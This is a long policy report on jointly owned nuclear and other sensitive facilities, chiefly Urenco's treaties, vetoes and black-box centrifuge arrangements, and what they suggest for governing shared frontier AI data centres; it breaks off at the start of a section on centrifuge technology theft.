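# Multinational ownership of sensitive technology facilities as a precedent for AI clusters

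## What is joint ownership of a sensitive facility?

Joint ownership of a sensitive facility means that several states, or companies they choose, together own and govern a facility that any one of them might misuse or struggle to pay for alone. Such an arrangement is usually called a consortium, and the state where the facility is located is called the host state. Governments have tried it with nuclear plants, laboratories and spacecraft, and several writers now propose it for the largest AI data centres.

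This report relies mainly on six cases. Urenco is a company that British, Dutch and German shareholders set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium in all three countries. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran were partners in Eurodif, which had one enrichment plant, in France. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, straddles the French-Swiss border. Intelsat ran the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents, and the United States was its largest shareholder. The International Space Station combines hardware from the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states. The sixth case is a reserve of reactor fuel material in Kazakhstan for countries whose ordinary supply has failed.

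### Enrichment

A facility is sensitive when the same equipment can serve both a civil purpose and a dangerous one. Uranium enrichment is the standard example. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to around 3.5 per cent for the most common power reactors and about 93 per cent for weapons. These figures come from *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a study by an independent group of experts for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants.

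Most new plants use gas centrifuges. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a fast-spinning cylinder. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, tend to move towards the wall, and the gas near the centre, which is slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many in series.

Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 is low-enriched uranium (LEU); at 20 per cent or more it is highly enriched uranium (HEU). The threshold matters because the IAEA classes HEU as material that a state could make into a nuclear explosive without enriching it further.

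Reactor uranium is closer to weapons uranium than the percentages suggest, because most of the enrichment work comes at the bottom of the scale. The IAEA's experts estimate that going from 0.7 to 2 per cent takes about as much work as going from 2 to 93, so a government that starts with ordinary reactor material has less than half the work left. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). By the standard formula, making a kilogram of weapons uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 200 SWU, and the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that inspectors treat as enough for one bomb would take about 5,400. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands had a capacity of 5.1 million SWU a year in 2025, which is about a thousand times as much.

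The machines and skills used in civilian enrichment can also be used to make weapons uranium, but the plant would need a different layout, so a site such as Almelo could not simply be switched over. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, says in *Uranium Enrichment* that weapons uranium would have to come from plants specially designed to reach 90 per cent or more. The IAEA's experts judged every enrichment technique they reviewed to be usable, more or less, in a secret weapons programme. They added that most industrialised countries could build a small centrifuge plant if cost were no concern.

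Safeguards, the usual answer to this problem, are inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The operator divides the plant into areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and periodically takes a physical inventory. The difference between the records and the inventory is called "material unaccounted for". IAEA inspectors independently verify the records and test whether measurement error can explain the difference. Safeguards may reveal a diversion, but they do not physically prevent a government from openly taking the material, which is one reason for interest in who owns and staffs the plant.

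### AI clusters

A frontier AI cluster is a large set of linked AI chips that can train or run the most capable models. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings Institution, 2026) lists chips, proprietary software, training data and weights as the valuable contents of such a site.

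An AI cluster, much like an enrichment plant, is sensitive because it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Developers can use the same chips to train a model that writes software or one that breaks into it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that governments worry in particular that coming systems will help people make cyber-weapons and even biological weapons.

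The sites are very large and growing fast. In late November 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of sites from satellite images and permits, ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first. It put the power of the site's computing hardware at 1,246 megawatts and its computing capacity at the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had ranked Colossus 2 second earlier that month, at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's site at New Carlisle. Epoch expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about four times in five. An operator can also split a site among many users and tasks, so a whole site does not necessarily work on one model. The trend is clearer than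 any single estimate. By Epoch's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Interest in old consortia comes from the fact that few organisations can pay for large AI clusters. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expects the cost of training frontier models to exclude all but the richest companies and states. If so, the most capable systems will belong to a handful of large firms or to national projects. As an alternative, Belfield proposes a joint project of the United States and its allies, and argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than either. Nuclear history is an obvious place to look for a model, because governments there also faced a few large, expensive and visible plants with civil and military uses. Belfield finds the AI supply chain even more concentrated than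 the nuclear one. Many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The argument assumes that more computing power will continue to produce better models. Belfield concedes that it would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or if developers learned to spread training over many scattered sites.

### Three legal forms

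Several states can own something together in three main ways, and the differences show when a member wants to leave or the partners quarrel.

States can create an international organisation with its own legal personality. The organisation owns the buildings, employs the staff and signs contracts in its own name, and it keeps the facility if a member state leaves. The host state usually grants it some immunity from local courts and police. CERN has this form. Intelsat adopted it in 1973, although telecommunications bodies from the member countries put up the money. The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan belongs to an existing organisation, the IAEA.

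Or they can own a company under a treaty, as with Urenco. The company holds the plants and sells the product under ordinary commercial law, while the treaty binds the governments on matters such as secrecy and weapons. The IAEA's experts pointed out that commercial contracts bind only the parties that sign them. Without a binding international agreement, a state also remains free to repeal or change the national law under which a facility operates. The experts named Eurodif as the example of a joint plant based on national legislation.

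The International Space Station has no joint owner. Each partner owns the modules it supplied, and an agreement among governments determines who may use what. A partner could legally leave with its property, but a module in orbit is not worth much without the others' power supply and engines.

The legal form of a jointly owned facility doesn't reliably show who controls it. For example, a multinational organisation can exist mostly on paper while one member's engineers run the facility, and a company can give a small shareholder a veto.

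### What an owner owns

"Ownership" can refer to four different things. A state with a tenth of the shares in an enrichment company may have a right to a tenth of the profit. It may have a right to collect a tenth of the enriched uranium. It may have a vote on budgets, customers and new plants, and that vote may count for a tenth, for much less, or as a veto if decisions require unanimity. And it may have full or partial physical control, through staff who work shifts at the plant, engineers who can repair the machines, or police who guard the gate.

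The founders of a jointly owned facility can assign ownership, output, technology, management and operation separately, and usually do. A member can therefore own shares in a plant for decades without its staff helping to operate it. At Eurodif, each member's share of the product matched its share of the investment, but France alone held the sensitive technology and managed and operated the plant. The IAEA's experts accordingly treated involvement as a scale, running from a bare supply contract through shared ownership, a part in management and a part in operation to joint research, design and construction.

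Some commercial AI sites already have one company as owner and another as user. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, and Anthropic, an AI developer, uses it. Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner of a large site under construction in the United Arab Emirates, and the American company OpenAI as its user. That site is also on Emirati land and subject to Emirati police and courts.

A claim on output also needs a more precise definition for AI than for uranium, because a cluster's output might mean hours of computing time, network access to a model that someone else runs, or a copy of the model's weights. A member that has the weights and its own chips can keep running the model after the partnership ends, while the operator can cut off network access at any time.

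### Three tests

The value of a member's share depends on the answers to three questions. Each has a legal answer, found in the treaty and the contracts, and a practical one, which depends on where the machines are, who can run them and how soon the other members would notice.

Unilateral use is use of the facility or its technology by one member without the others' consent. At an enrichment plant, a member might secretly remove material. It might also copy the know-how into a secret plant at home, and could then attribute its purchases, research and any stray traces of enriched uranium to the shared plant. Mixed staffing makes removing material harder, because people of several nationalities would have to collude. But it also lets partners learn how the plant works, and the IAEA's experts found that the more access participants have to sensitive technology, the greater the risk that it spreads.

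*Could a member be shut out?* Denial of supply means refusing to give a member the output its share entitles it to. The IAEA's experts saw a risk that a state with enrichment plants would cut off others to gain leverage, for reasons unrelated to weapons. Some refusals are justified, such as when a customer hasn't paid or has broken its safeguards obligations. It therefore matters who in each consortium decides whether a refusal is justified, and whether the excluded member can get supplies elsewhere during the dispute.

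*Could the host state take the facility?* Host seizure means that the host state takes physical or legal control against the other members' will. The IAEA's experts called the nuclear version "breakout". The host expels the foreign staff, withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the 1968 agreement under which most states renounced nuclear weapons), thereby ending its safeguards agreement, and runs the plant for itself. Seizure can also take milder forms. Brookings notes that a government may have lawful powers to make a data centre's operator disclose data or alter its operations. It also warns that a host can gain leverage because moving elsewhere would be so expensive for its partners. A host with those powers may get much of what it wants without physically taking over the facility.

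An arrangement that does well on one test often does worse on another. If one state keeps all the technology, the other members cannot copy it, but without it they also cannot run the plant if that state stops deliveries. Spreading plants and knowledge among the members protects them against a cut-off but gives each of them more to misuse. The IAEA's experts faced the same difficulty when they sought both assurance against the spread of weapons and assurance of supply. They found that an arrangement can seldom provide either one in full, and thought it even harder to satisfy both.

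## Could one member of Urenco act alone?

Urenco has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, and since 2010 has also run one in New Mexico. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the shares, and two German energy companies, RWE and E.ON, each own a sixth. In 2013 Urenco had nearly 30 per cent of the world market for enrichment services, according to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

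Whether a member can act alone depends on what it wants to do. A member needs the consent of both partners for Urenco to sell enriched uranium to a fourth country, but Britain may not need that consent to use centrifuge technology for its own submarine fuel. A British request in June 2026 made this a practical question.

### The Treaty of Almelo

The three governments signed the treaty on 4 March 1970, and it entered into force on 19 July 1971. The UK government published the treaty's seventeen articles in *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971). Only Britain had nuclear weapons, but all three countries had made progress with centrifuges on their own and wanted a European source of reactor fuel that could compete with other suppliers.

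Article I gives each government, or the companies it names, the right to take part in the joint enterprises "on a basis of equality of interest". This is why ownership is divided into thirds, and why two utilities hold the German third instead of the German state.

Article II creates a Joint Committee to supervise the collaboration. Each government sends one representative with one vote, and the committee takes all its decisions unanimously. The chair rotates every year and the governments split the administrative costs equally, so a member gains no weight from having the largest plant. The committee decides on

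- exports of equipment or material, including enriched uranium, to places outside the three countries;
- transfers of information to such places, and licences to use it there;
- the ownership of the joint enterprises, and any change in it;
- the sites of major installations;
- questions about safeguards, secrecy and security.

The committee also approves research the governments pay for jointly. It had to approve contract clauses with major financial implications while Urenco was building its first 350,000 SWU of annual capacity, about a fifteenth of what Almelo alone had in 2025. The companies must carry out any directive the committee issues under these powers.

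Unanimity gives every government a veto over the matters on this list. It helps a government less when it wants to stop something the companies are already free to do, because a directive to stop would also need three votes. The clauses on exports, information and licences also apply only to transfers that leave the three countries, so they do not require the committee to approve a shipment of centrifuges from the Netherlands to England.

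Under Article IX, the members can make agreements with other states only jointly. When Urenco wanted to build in New Mexico, the three governments first concluded a treaty with the United States, in 1992. They could attach whatever conditions they liked to it, but Article II does not give them the same power over each other.

Under Article III, no member government may engage in, promote or assist commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the collaboration. A government with a plan for new commercial research must first offer it to the joint enterprise. If the enterprise has not accepted after four months, the government may do the work itself, but it must then offer the results on fair terms and wait another four months before using them. A member can therefore act alone even in commerce if the joint enterprise accepts neither offer.

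The same article protects a member whose partners do not want to expand. Urenco must use its best endeavours to fill all enrichment orders from customers in the three countries, even if this requires new capacity. For example, Dutch power companies might order more than the existing plants can deliver while Britain and Germany refuse to pay for more centrifuges. Urenco would then have to fill the orders if the Dutch government or Dutch firms provided the missing money. This safeguard against denial of supply is imperfect, because the Joint Committee must still approve the site of any major new installation and an unwilling partner could obstruct the project at that stage.

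The limits on weapons use do not bind the members equally. In Article VI the governments undertake, "jointly and separately", that nothing they obtain through the collaboration will help a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire nuclear weapons. The article defines such a state as any state, expressly including a member of the treaty, that had not made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Germany and the Netherlands meet that definition, but Britain, which tested its first bomb in 1952, does not. A further clause forbids the joint enterprises from producing weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. That clause applies at Capenhurst as much as at Almelo, but it does not cover fuel for submarine reactors.

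Under Article VIII, a dispute between members about what these rules mean goes to the Joint Committee and then to the governments. If they fail to settle it, any government involved may ask for arbitration by a panel of three, which decides by majority and without appeal. If a government does not appoint its arbitrator within two months, the President of the European Court of Human Rights can do so. But any other member can prevent the arbitration by objecting on security grounds, and the article contains no test of whether the objection is sound. Almost any dispute over centrifuge designs or military fuel touches on security, so the disputes in which a member would most want an outside ruling are the least likely to get one.

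A dissatisfied member can also leave. Since July 1981, ten years after the Treaty of Almelo took effect, any government has been free to withdraw on one year's notice. Article XV provides for prompt negotiations about the consequences but contains no formula for dividing plants or staff. Article XVII keeps the rules on secrecy, weapons use and safeguards in force until the governments agree on replacements, but not the ban on commercial competition. Under this treaty alone, a former member could therefore sell enrichment on its own, as long as it protected the classified designs and kept to the limits on weapons. It would still have to take account of the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, which brought France into centrifuge manufacture and has its own commercial ban.

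### The Brazil dispute

The veto on exports was first seriously tested in the 1970s. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and Urenco was to supply enriched uranium for the first of them. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Urenco would have supplied ordinary reactor fuel, far below weapons grade, but used fuel contains plutonium. The worry was that Brazil could extract the plutonium by reprocessing the fuel and use it in a bomb.

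Under Article II, the export needed all three governments' votes. Urenco's duty to fill orders covers only customers in the members' own territories, so Brazil could not appeal to it. Each government had also promised separately that the collaboration would not help another country to get the bomb, so the Dutch could not easily treat the contract as West Germany's affair. Dutch politicians wanted any plutonium extracted from Urenco's fuel to go into international storage, a stricter condition than routine inspection. The British and West German governments wanted the contract to proceed and pressed the Dutch to give way.

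In 1978 the Dutch government agreed to the supply. The compromise left the details of plutonium storage to be settled before Brazil could begin extracting any. The Netherlands clearly had a legal right to refuse, and used it to bargain over terms.

The Dutch had good reason not to refuse outright. They needed their partners' votes for every foreign customer and every large extension at Almelo, and in 1981 both partners would gain the right to give notice. Any member of a small consortium that decides by unanimity has similar reasons to use its veto sparingly. One dispute is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that a right to block will change the conditions of a deal more often than it will prevent the deal.

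Members have continued to raise objections since then. Hibbs and Rengifo mention several times when a government was uneasy, for diplomatic or security reasons, about a prospective foreign partner for Urenco. They found the Dutch especially watchful, partly because A. Q. Khan, who later worked on Pakistan's bomb, stole centrifuge know-how from the Netherlands in the 1970s. A European enrichment expert told them that if a shareholder tried to sway the Joint Committee on a proliferation question, "the Netherlands would say no".

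### The British request of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help re-establish a fuel cycle for military reactors. The company stressed that the idea was the government's. Britain had said in November 2024 that it meant to rebuild this capability.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* explains the background. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain made its own at an older plant at Capenhurst until 1962 and has since relied on the United States. The United States stopped producing highly enriched uranium altogether in 1992 and has since fuelled its navy with material left over from its weapons programme. It now plans a new enrichment plant, but Britain can't be sure how much uranium the United States will be able to spare. Urenco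 owns the only enrichment plant operating in Britain.

There are two ways in which Urenco's technology could serve the submarines, and the treaty treats them differently.

Urenco could make the fuel in its own plant at Capenhurst. This would be lawful, because the treaty bans the joint enterprises from making weapons-grade uranium only when it is for explosives. The plant would have to stay on the list of facilities open to international inspection, although Britain's agreement with the IAEA would let the government withdraw the military material itself from inspection. The International Panel on Fissile Materials considers the company a bigger obstacle. The governments created Urenco for commercial work, and the panel thinks the partners would be unlikely to approve military production in a shared plant.

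Britain could instead build a separate plant, which the panel considers more practical. Article III forbids only *commercial* enrichment outside the consortium, and a state that makes fuel for its own navy is not selling anything. A plant outside Urenco would also not be covered by the treaty's safeguards. The promise about weapons in Article VI is meant to prevent new nuclear powers from emerging, so it does not restrict what Britain does for itself. The panel concludes that the partners have no legal power under the treaties to prevent such a plant.

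That conclusion seems right as far as building is concerned. I would add one complication about the technology, which the panel's analysis leaves out.

Article IV lets a member use information it received under the treaty only for the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". A British naval plant would fall outside the collaboration. If the partners agreed at the founding that Britain could use the technology for defence, the exception covers the plant. Otherwise, Germany and the Netherlands could argue that the plant breaches Article IV, at least if it uses designs that came from them. They might never get a ruling, because Britain could block arbitration on security grounds.

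The Dutch government maintains that Britain did secure such a right. In a letter to parliament on the day of Urenco's announcement, Dutch foreign minister Berendsen wrote that when the company was founded, Britain had reserved the possibility of using its technology for national defence, and that Urenco is therefore obliged to cooperate (Berendsen, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). Berendsen also described the company's involvement as compatible with international law and the British plan as a contribution to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies.

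None of the treaty's seventeen articles contains a duty to support a member's defence programme, and the letter does not identify the document that does. The International Panel on Fissile Materials could not establish whether anyone had written the reservation down at the time, though it agrees that the treaty's structure allows for one. A memorandum sent with the letter states that the nature of the subject rules out publishing more detail, so outsiders have to take the obligation largely on trust. The obligation is also a much bigger claim than the panel's, because it means that a company two-thirds owned by others has to help, whereas the partners need not take part if a member exercises a right to build its own plant.

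Germany took longer to respond. Die Linke, a left-wing opposition party, questioned the government, and Rita Schwarzelühr-Sutter, a state secretary in the environment ministry, replied in July. *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, quotes her as saying that the British plans are consistent with international law, particularly the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Almelo. She added that Britain does not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany.

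The assurance about uranium does not cover know-how. Urenco's research arm is based in Gronau. According to *Deutscher Urananreicherer*, a report in the Berlin daily taz, neither the state secretary nor Urenco would say whether the research arm will supply services or know-how to the British programme. The regional ministry that supervises nuclear sites told the newspaper that it did not know, and that the research company was outside its nuclear supervision.

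German critics believe their government could simply refuse. Mareike Hermeier, who speaks for Die Linke on nuclear safety in the German parliament, told the newspaper taz that the Treaty of Almelo requires unanimity and so gives each member a veto. Campaigners near Gronau have called on the government to use it.

Hermeier is right that the Joint Committee must be unanimous, but a member can veto only decisions that come before it. The committee votes on exports from the three countries, and centrifuges for a British plant would stay inside them. As the International Panel on Fissile Materials reads the treaty, the committee has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member or to attach conditions to their supply. The critics would have a better case if Urenco itself built the plant as part of the collaboration, because the committee would then have to approve the site. They might also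 try to bring the matter before the committee as a question of secrecy or security. Both arguments are open to dispute, and the German government has shown no wish to make either.

The panel thinks the partners' real leverage is on the board of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which supplies Urenco's centrifuges. Urenco and the French company Orano each own half of ETC. Germany, the Netherlands or France could instruct its representatives on the board to vote against supplying a British military plant. The Treaty of Cardiff guarantees supply to the partners, but the panel thinks this guarantee would not cover such a plant. Britain may therefore have the right to build an enrichment hall but no centrifuges to put in it.

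A government's power to block supply through ETC's board depends on details that the panel does not give, such as the majority the board needs and how far a government can direct its members. Germany's position looks the weakest, because utilities rather than the state own its third of Urenco. If the Dutch are right that Urenco is obliged to cooperate, a vote against supply could itself be a breach. The panel doubts that anyone will try to block it. The Dutch government has all but approved the request, and France has little reason to object because it already fuels its submarines with LEU from a plant that uses ETC's centrifuges. A board decision would formally be an internal company matter, and the panel warns that parliaments and the public might learn little about it.

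### Selling the shares

Urenco's owners have wanted to sell for much of the company's recent history, and their attempts show how little a shareholder can do without the governments. The Joint Committee must approve any change in ownership, so a seller needs the consent of all three governments.

In 2013 it looked as if the whole company might be sold. The British government announced in April that it would go ahead with plans to sell some or all of its one-third stake, under a policy of selling public assets to reduce the national debt. RWE and E.ON had been trying to sell their shares for over a decade, and Germany's decision in 2011 to phase out nuclear power had made them more determined. The Dutch government had preferred to keep the existing structure on security grounds, but in May it agreed to sell as well. Dutch officials expected a better price if all the shares were sold together,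 since the buyer would then get control. Press reports named possible buyers in Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and some estimates valued Urenco at around $15 billion.

The Dutch consent came with conditions. As Hibbs and Rengifo describe them, the governments would keep a say in new enrichment contracts and the appointment of directors, and could dismiss a director who exposed the company to proliferation risks. They would approve each shareholder and the size of its stake, and could remove shareholders' voting rights and veto later sales. The other sellers and the interested buyers replied that nobody would want shares on those terms. A buyer would have paid for a controlling interest but received something closer to a right to dividends.

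Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale would pose little danger because the governments, not the shareholders, are responsible for protecting centrifuge technology, and new owners would have had no seat on the committees that do so. The same limits also explain why buyers were reluctant. A foreign owner also could not have arranged for a plant in its own country without the agreement of all three governments. Hibbs and Rengifo still recommended a new agreement among the three to set out their duties more clearly. No sale followed, and in June 2026 the shareholdings were the same as in 2013.

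The question returned in November 2026, when the Bundestag's budget committee finished its work on the 2027 budget overnight into 13 November. Some members were surprised to find a new item of €4 billion for buying and holding stakes in unnamed energy companies. The German newspapers Welt and Handelsblatt reported that the money was for the third of Urenco owned by RWE and E.ON, a price that would value the whole company at €12 billion. *Was auf die Bürger mit dem 560-Milliarden-Haushalt zukommt*, a Süddeutsche Zeitung report by Bauchmüller, Höhne and colleagues, also linked the item to Urenco. The government would not explain the item, and the utilities declined to comment.

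The reported motives are different but compatible. dpa-AFX's *RWE-Aktie und E.ON-Aktie steigen* (2026), a news agency report based on Welt, says the stake has had no strategic value for the two utilities since the nuclear phase-out, and that the growing military side of Urenco's work has made them uneasy. According to Handelsblatt's sources, as relayed by Dagens PS, the government wanted to keep the shares from another buyer and acted at Britain's request, because Britain needs Urenco as it modernises its nuclear deterrent. E.ON's chief executive had already said that the company could consider a sale only with the federal government's consent, according to a Reuters text in taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg*.

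Politicians disagreed about the purchase. Roderich Kiesewetter, a defence specialist in the governing CDU, said it was sensible because Germany cannot rely on American nuclear protection for ever. In *Atomare Rüstung*, Wyputta (2026) reported criticism from all sides and described the plan as Germany's entry into the nuclear arms race.

On 27 November the Bundestag passed the budget by 316 votes to 260, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag beschließt Haushalt* (2026). The €4 billion was in the budget for general financial administration. *Etats der Bundesschuld und der Allgemeinen Finanzverwaltung* (Müller, 2026), a notice on the parliament's website, listed that part for a vote without debate.

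The item probably stayed in the final budget, although the published totals do not prove it. German budget law counts the purchase of company shares as investment. Presse Augsburg's *Bundestag verabschiedet Haushalt 2027 mit Stromsteuersenkung* gives €61.85 billion for investment in the final budget, and *Bundeshaushalt 2027*, an article on a site for investors, gives the same figure for the committee's version. However, total spending fell by about €5 billion between the two versions, so parts of the budget changed.

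Even if the money is available, it only allows the government to buy. No report of a completed purchase had appeared by the end of November. The Joint Committee would have to agree to a change of owner, but it seems unlikely to refuse if Britain did ask for the purchase.

Buying the utilities' stake would not change Germany's vote on the Joint Committee, because the vote belongs to the government whoever holds the shares. But as a shareholder, the German state could instruct its own representatives at Urenco, and through Urenco at ETC. It now has to work through two utilities that would rather leave. If Handelsblatt's sources are right, Britain has asked Germany to buy the stake, even though this would make it easier for a later German government to hold up the supply of centrifuges.

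## Can a state host a plant without learning how it works?

France and the United States each have a large enrichment plant whose operator may not see the design of its centrifuges. The industry calls such a plant a black box. According to a trade-journal article reprinted in Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire"'s *François Fillon visite l’usine Georges-Besse2 au Tricastin* (2009), this means that a customer owns and operates the plant but may not obtain design information on its critical processes. The restriction matters because a state that can build centrifuges, instead of depending on the ones it receives, could put up a second plant in secret.

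### How black-box supply works

ETC, the supplier that Urenco shares with Orano, designs and makes the centrifuges. Areva, Orano's predecessor in French enrichment, became half-owner of ETC in 2006. Urenco gave ETC the know-how it had built up over three decades, and ETC licensed both owners to use the technology. Neither owner has direct access to the designs, and ETC describes both simply as customers. In principle, even Urenco's own plants in Europe are therefore black boxes, as Hibbs and Rengifo call them.

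Some of the sensitive work must happen in the host country. The *NEF Safety Analysis Report* (2004) includes a Centrifuge Assembly Building in its plans for the New Mexico site. ETC protects its designs during assembly by dividing classified information into separate compartments. Hibbs and Rengifo report that some of the people who build a plant's centrifuges receive only a limited amount of this information. Paul Dawson, an ETC manager, said in 2005 that Areva would not learn how to build the machines while setting up its plant.

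Once the machines are running, the operator's staff can feed in uranium gas, collect the product and keep the power and cooling systems going without opening a centrifuge. "The interesting things in a centrifuge plant are what's inside the covers," Dawson said, and Areva would not see those. The staff do learn how the machines perform and break down, and the treaties treat much of that as secret too.

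Centrifuges run for years, and operators do not rush to replace each one that stops. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Managing Urenco’s centrifuges*, a Urenco manager describes replacing failed machines with new ones as a refurbishment that restores a plant to full capacity. Operators have to get the new machines from ETC.

A failed machine must still be kept secret, because its materials and dimensions reveal much of the design. The treaties define classified information to include whatever is built into the equipment, so a broken rotor has the same legal status as a drawing of one. The treaties do not specify how to dispose of failed machines. Russia, which built three plants in China on black-box terms in the 1990s, is reportedly stricter in practice and does not let Chinese staff see any components, even when a machine is removed.

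Governments, not the companies, decide who gets a clearance. Under the treaty with France, which sets out the rules in most detail, anyone who wants to see information graded confidential or higher must have a need to know and be authorised by a national agency. Someone who is not British, Dutch, German or French also needs the agreement of all four governments. Classified papers cross borders by diplomatic bag or another agreed secure route, and each state must check its registered secret documents once a year.

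### The plant in New Mexico

The British, Dutch and German governments signed the Treaty of Washington with the United States on 24 July 1992. They drafted it for a plant in Louisiana that was never built, and it now covers Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico. The full text is in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, as *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (1992).

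Under Article III, the technology, the plant and the uranium in it "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The restriction also covers any plutonium that a reactor later makes from the uranium. It is stricter than the ban in the Treaty of Almelo, because the word "peaceful" seems to rule out making submarine fuel at an American plant.

The United States may pass the technology on only to the other parties. It needs the three governments' written consent to use information obtained through the treaty for anything other than the treaty's purposes. It also needs their agreement to lower the security classification of European documents.

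The host state does see some of the design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, cannot license a plant without evidence that it is safe, and the treaty obliges the Europeans to supply what American law requires for protecting the secrets. Hibbs and Rengifo found that a few people at the commission and at Urenco's American subsidiary had received classified design information. They call such exceptions "gray" areas. A host that insists on regulating a plant itself will probably always need some exceptions of this kind.

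The treaty also limits what the supplier can learn from the plant. American law classifies data generated there as Restricted Data, and the annex allows Urenco to receive only data from which it would learn nothing new. Urenco therefore had to write a guide to everything it expected its centrifuges to do, including rare faults. A reviewer approved by the American regulator compares outgoing data with the guide, and the regulator audits a sample. If a centrifuge behaves in a way that Urenco has never seen, the United States can withhold the details, even though Urenco developed the machine. The governments thought this unlikely. They also conceded that the screening could not be complete, because Urenco's staff would be in the plant giving technical support.

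The Europeans can do little to enforce these rules. The treaty provides for consultation if the parties disagree about its meaning, but not for arbitration. If someone in the United States leaks a design, American authorities alone decide whether to prosecute. International inspection is not guaranteed either. The United States must put the plant on the list from which the IAEA may choose, and the governments promise only to use their best endeavours to have it inspected as the plants in Europe are.

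The treaty's duties last a long time. It entered into force on 1 February 1995, according to the *Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1992) entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Its first thirty years have passed, and with no termination on record it should now be in its automatic fifteen-year extension. Even after the treaty ends, the limits on use, transfer and disclosure continue for as long as any of the equipment remains in the United States, unless all four governments agree that it is no longer usable.

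### The plant in France

France needed centrifuges because Areva wanted to replace its old diffusion plant, which used far more electricity. World Nuclear News' *Areva's American enrichment plan* puts the licensed capacity of the replacement, Georges Besse II, at up to 8.2 million SWU a year. The Treaty of Cardiff, signed on 12 July 2005 and printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), made the purchase possible.

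The treaty gives Areva, the French operator, an unusually strong claim to supply. Nothing in the treaty may hinder the right of Urenco and Areva to receive centrifuges from ETC "in such quantities as they certify is necessary" for their enrichment work, so the customers decide how many they need. The four governments must also ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants on their territories.

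France also gained a vote on the Quadripartite Committee, which supervises ETC and, like Urenco's Joint Committee, decides unanimously. The committee must approve any transfer of the technology outside the four countries, any change in the control of ETC, and the sites of ETC's factories. France can therefore block the export of the design, even though its own enrichment company is not allowed to read it.

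In return, France accepted that the Treaty of Almelo's ban on weapons-grade uranium for explosives applies to any operator using the technology on its territory. Any French plant with ETC's machines must stay under IAEA safeguards. Neither the government nor Areva may develop centrifuges commercially on its own without first offering the project to ETC.

Article VII forbids giving ETC's shareholders classified information "by reason of such shareholding". Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire" saw this as a humiliation. In its view, France was paying a high price for technology it could not see, and joint ownership of ETC was a way to hide this. The group was right that owning half of ETC does not entitle Areva to the designs. But France has a right to machines and a veto, which an ordinary customer would not have.

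The secrecy also restricts the French company more than it restricts France itself. A French citizen with a clearance and a need to know may see the designs, and ETC has a subsidiary in France, according to Urenco. The treaty requires a French agency to help protect the designs. The French government could probably find a few French experts who already understand the centrifuges, although using their knowledge outside the collaboration would break the treaty.

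A later agreement tried to restrict access to data within ETC by nationality. The five governments signed it in Paris in 2011 for a plant that Areva planned in the United States but never built. Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), ETC could receive certain American data but had to withhold from its French staff any that would be new to Areva, and from its British, Dutch and German staff any that would be new to Urenco.

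The owners are also competitors, so separate rules protect their business secrets from each other. When the European Commission cleared the joint venture in 2006, it required that no commercially sensitive information about enrichment pass between them through ETC, according to Urenco's *Governance*.

France cannot leave as quickly as a member of Urenco can. The Treaty of Cardiff runs for thirty years from July 2006, and a government can withdraw only at the end of that term or at the end of a later ten-year extension. The rules on weapons, inspection and secrecy still apply after a withdrawal, as they do under the Treaty of Almelo.

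### What Khan and the German engineers took

Urenco's technology had leaked twice before these treaties existed. Hibbs and Rengifo trace secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran to A. Q. Khan's theft in the 1970s, and note that Iraqi agents also stole the technology. Court cases, a Dutch government inquiry and later weapons inspections have established the main facts, though some details still rest on the recollections of people involved.

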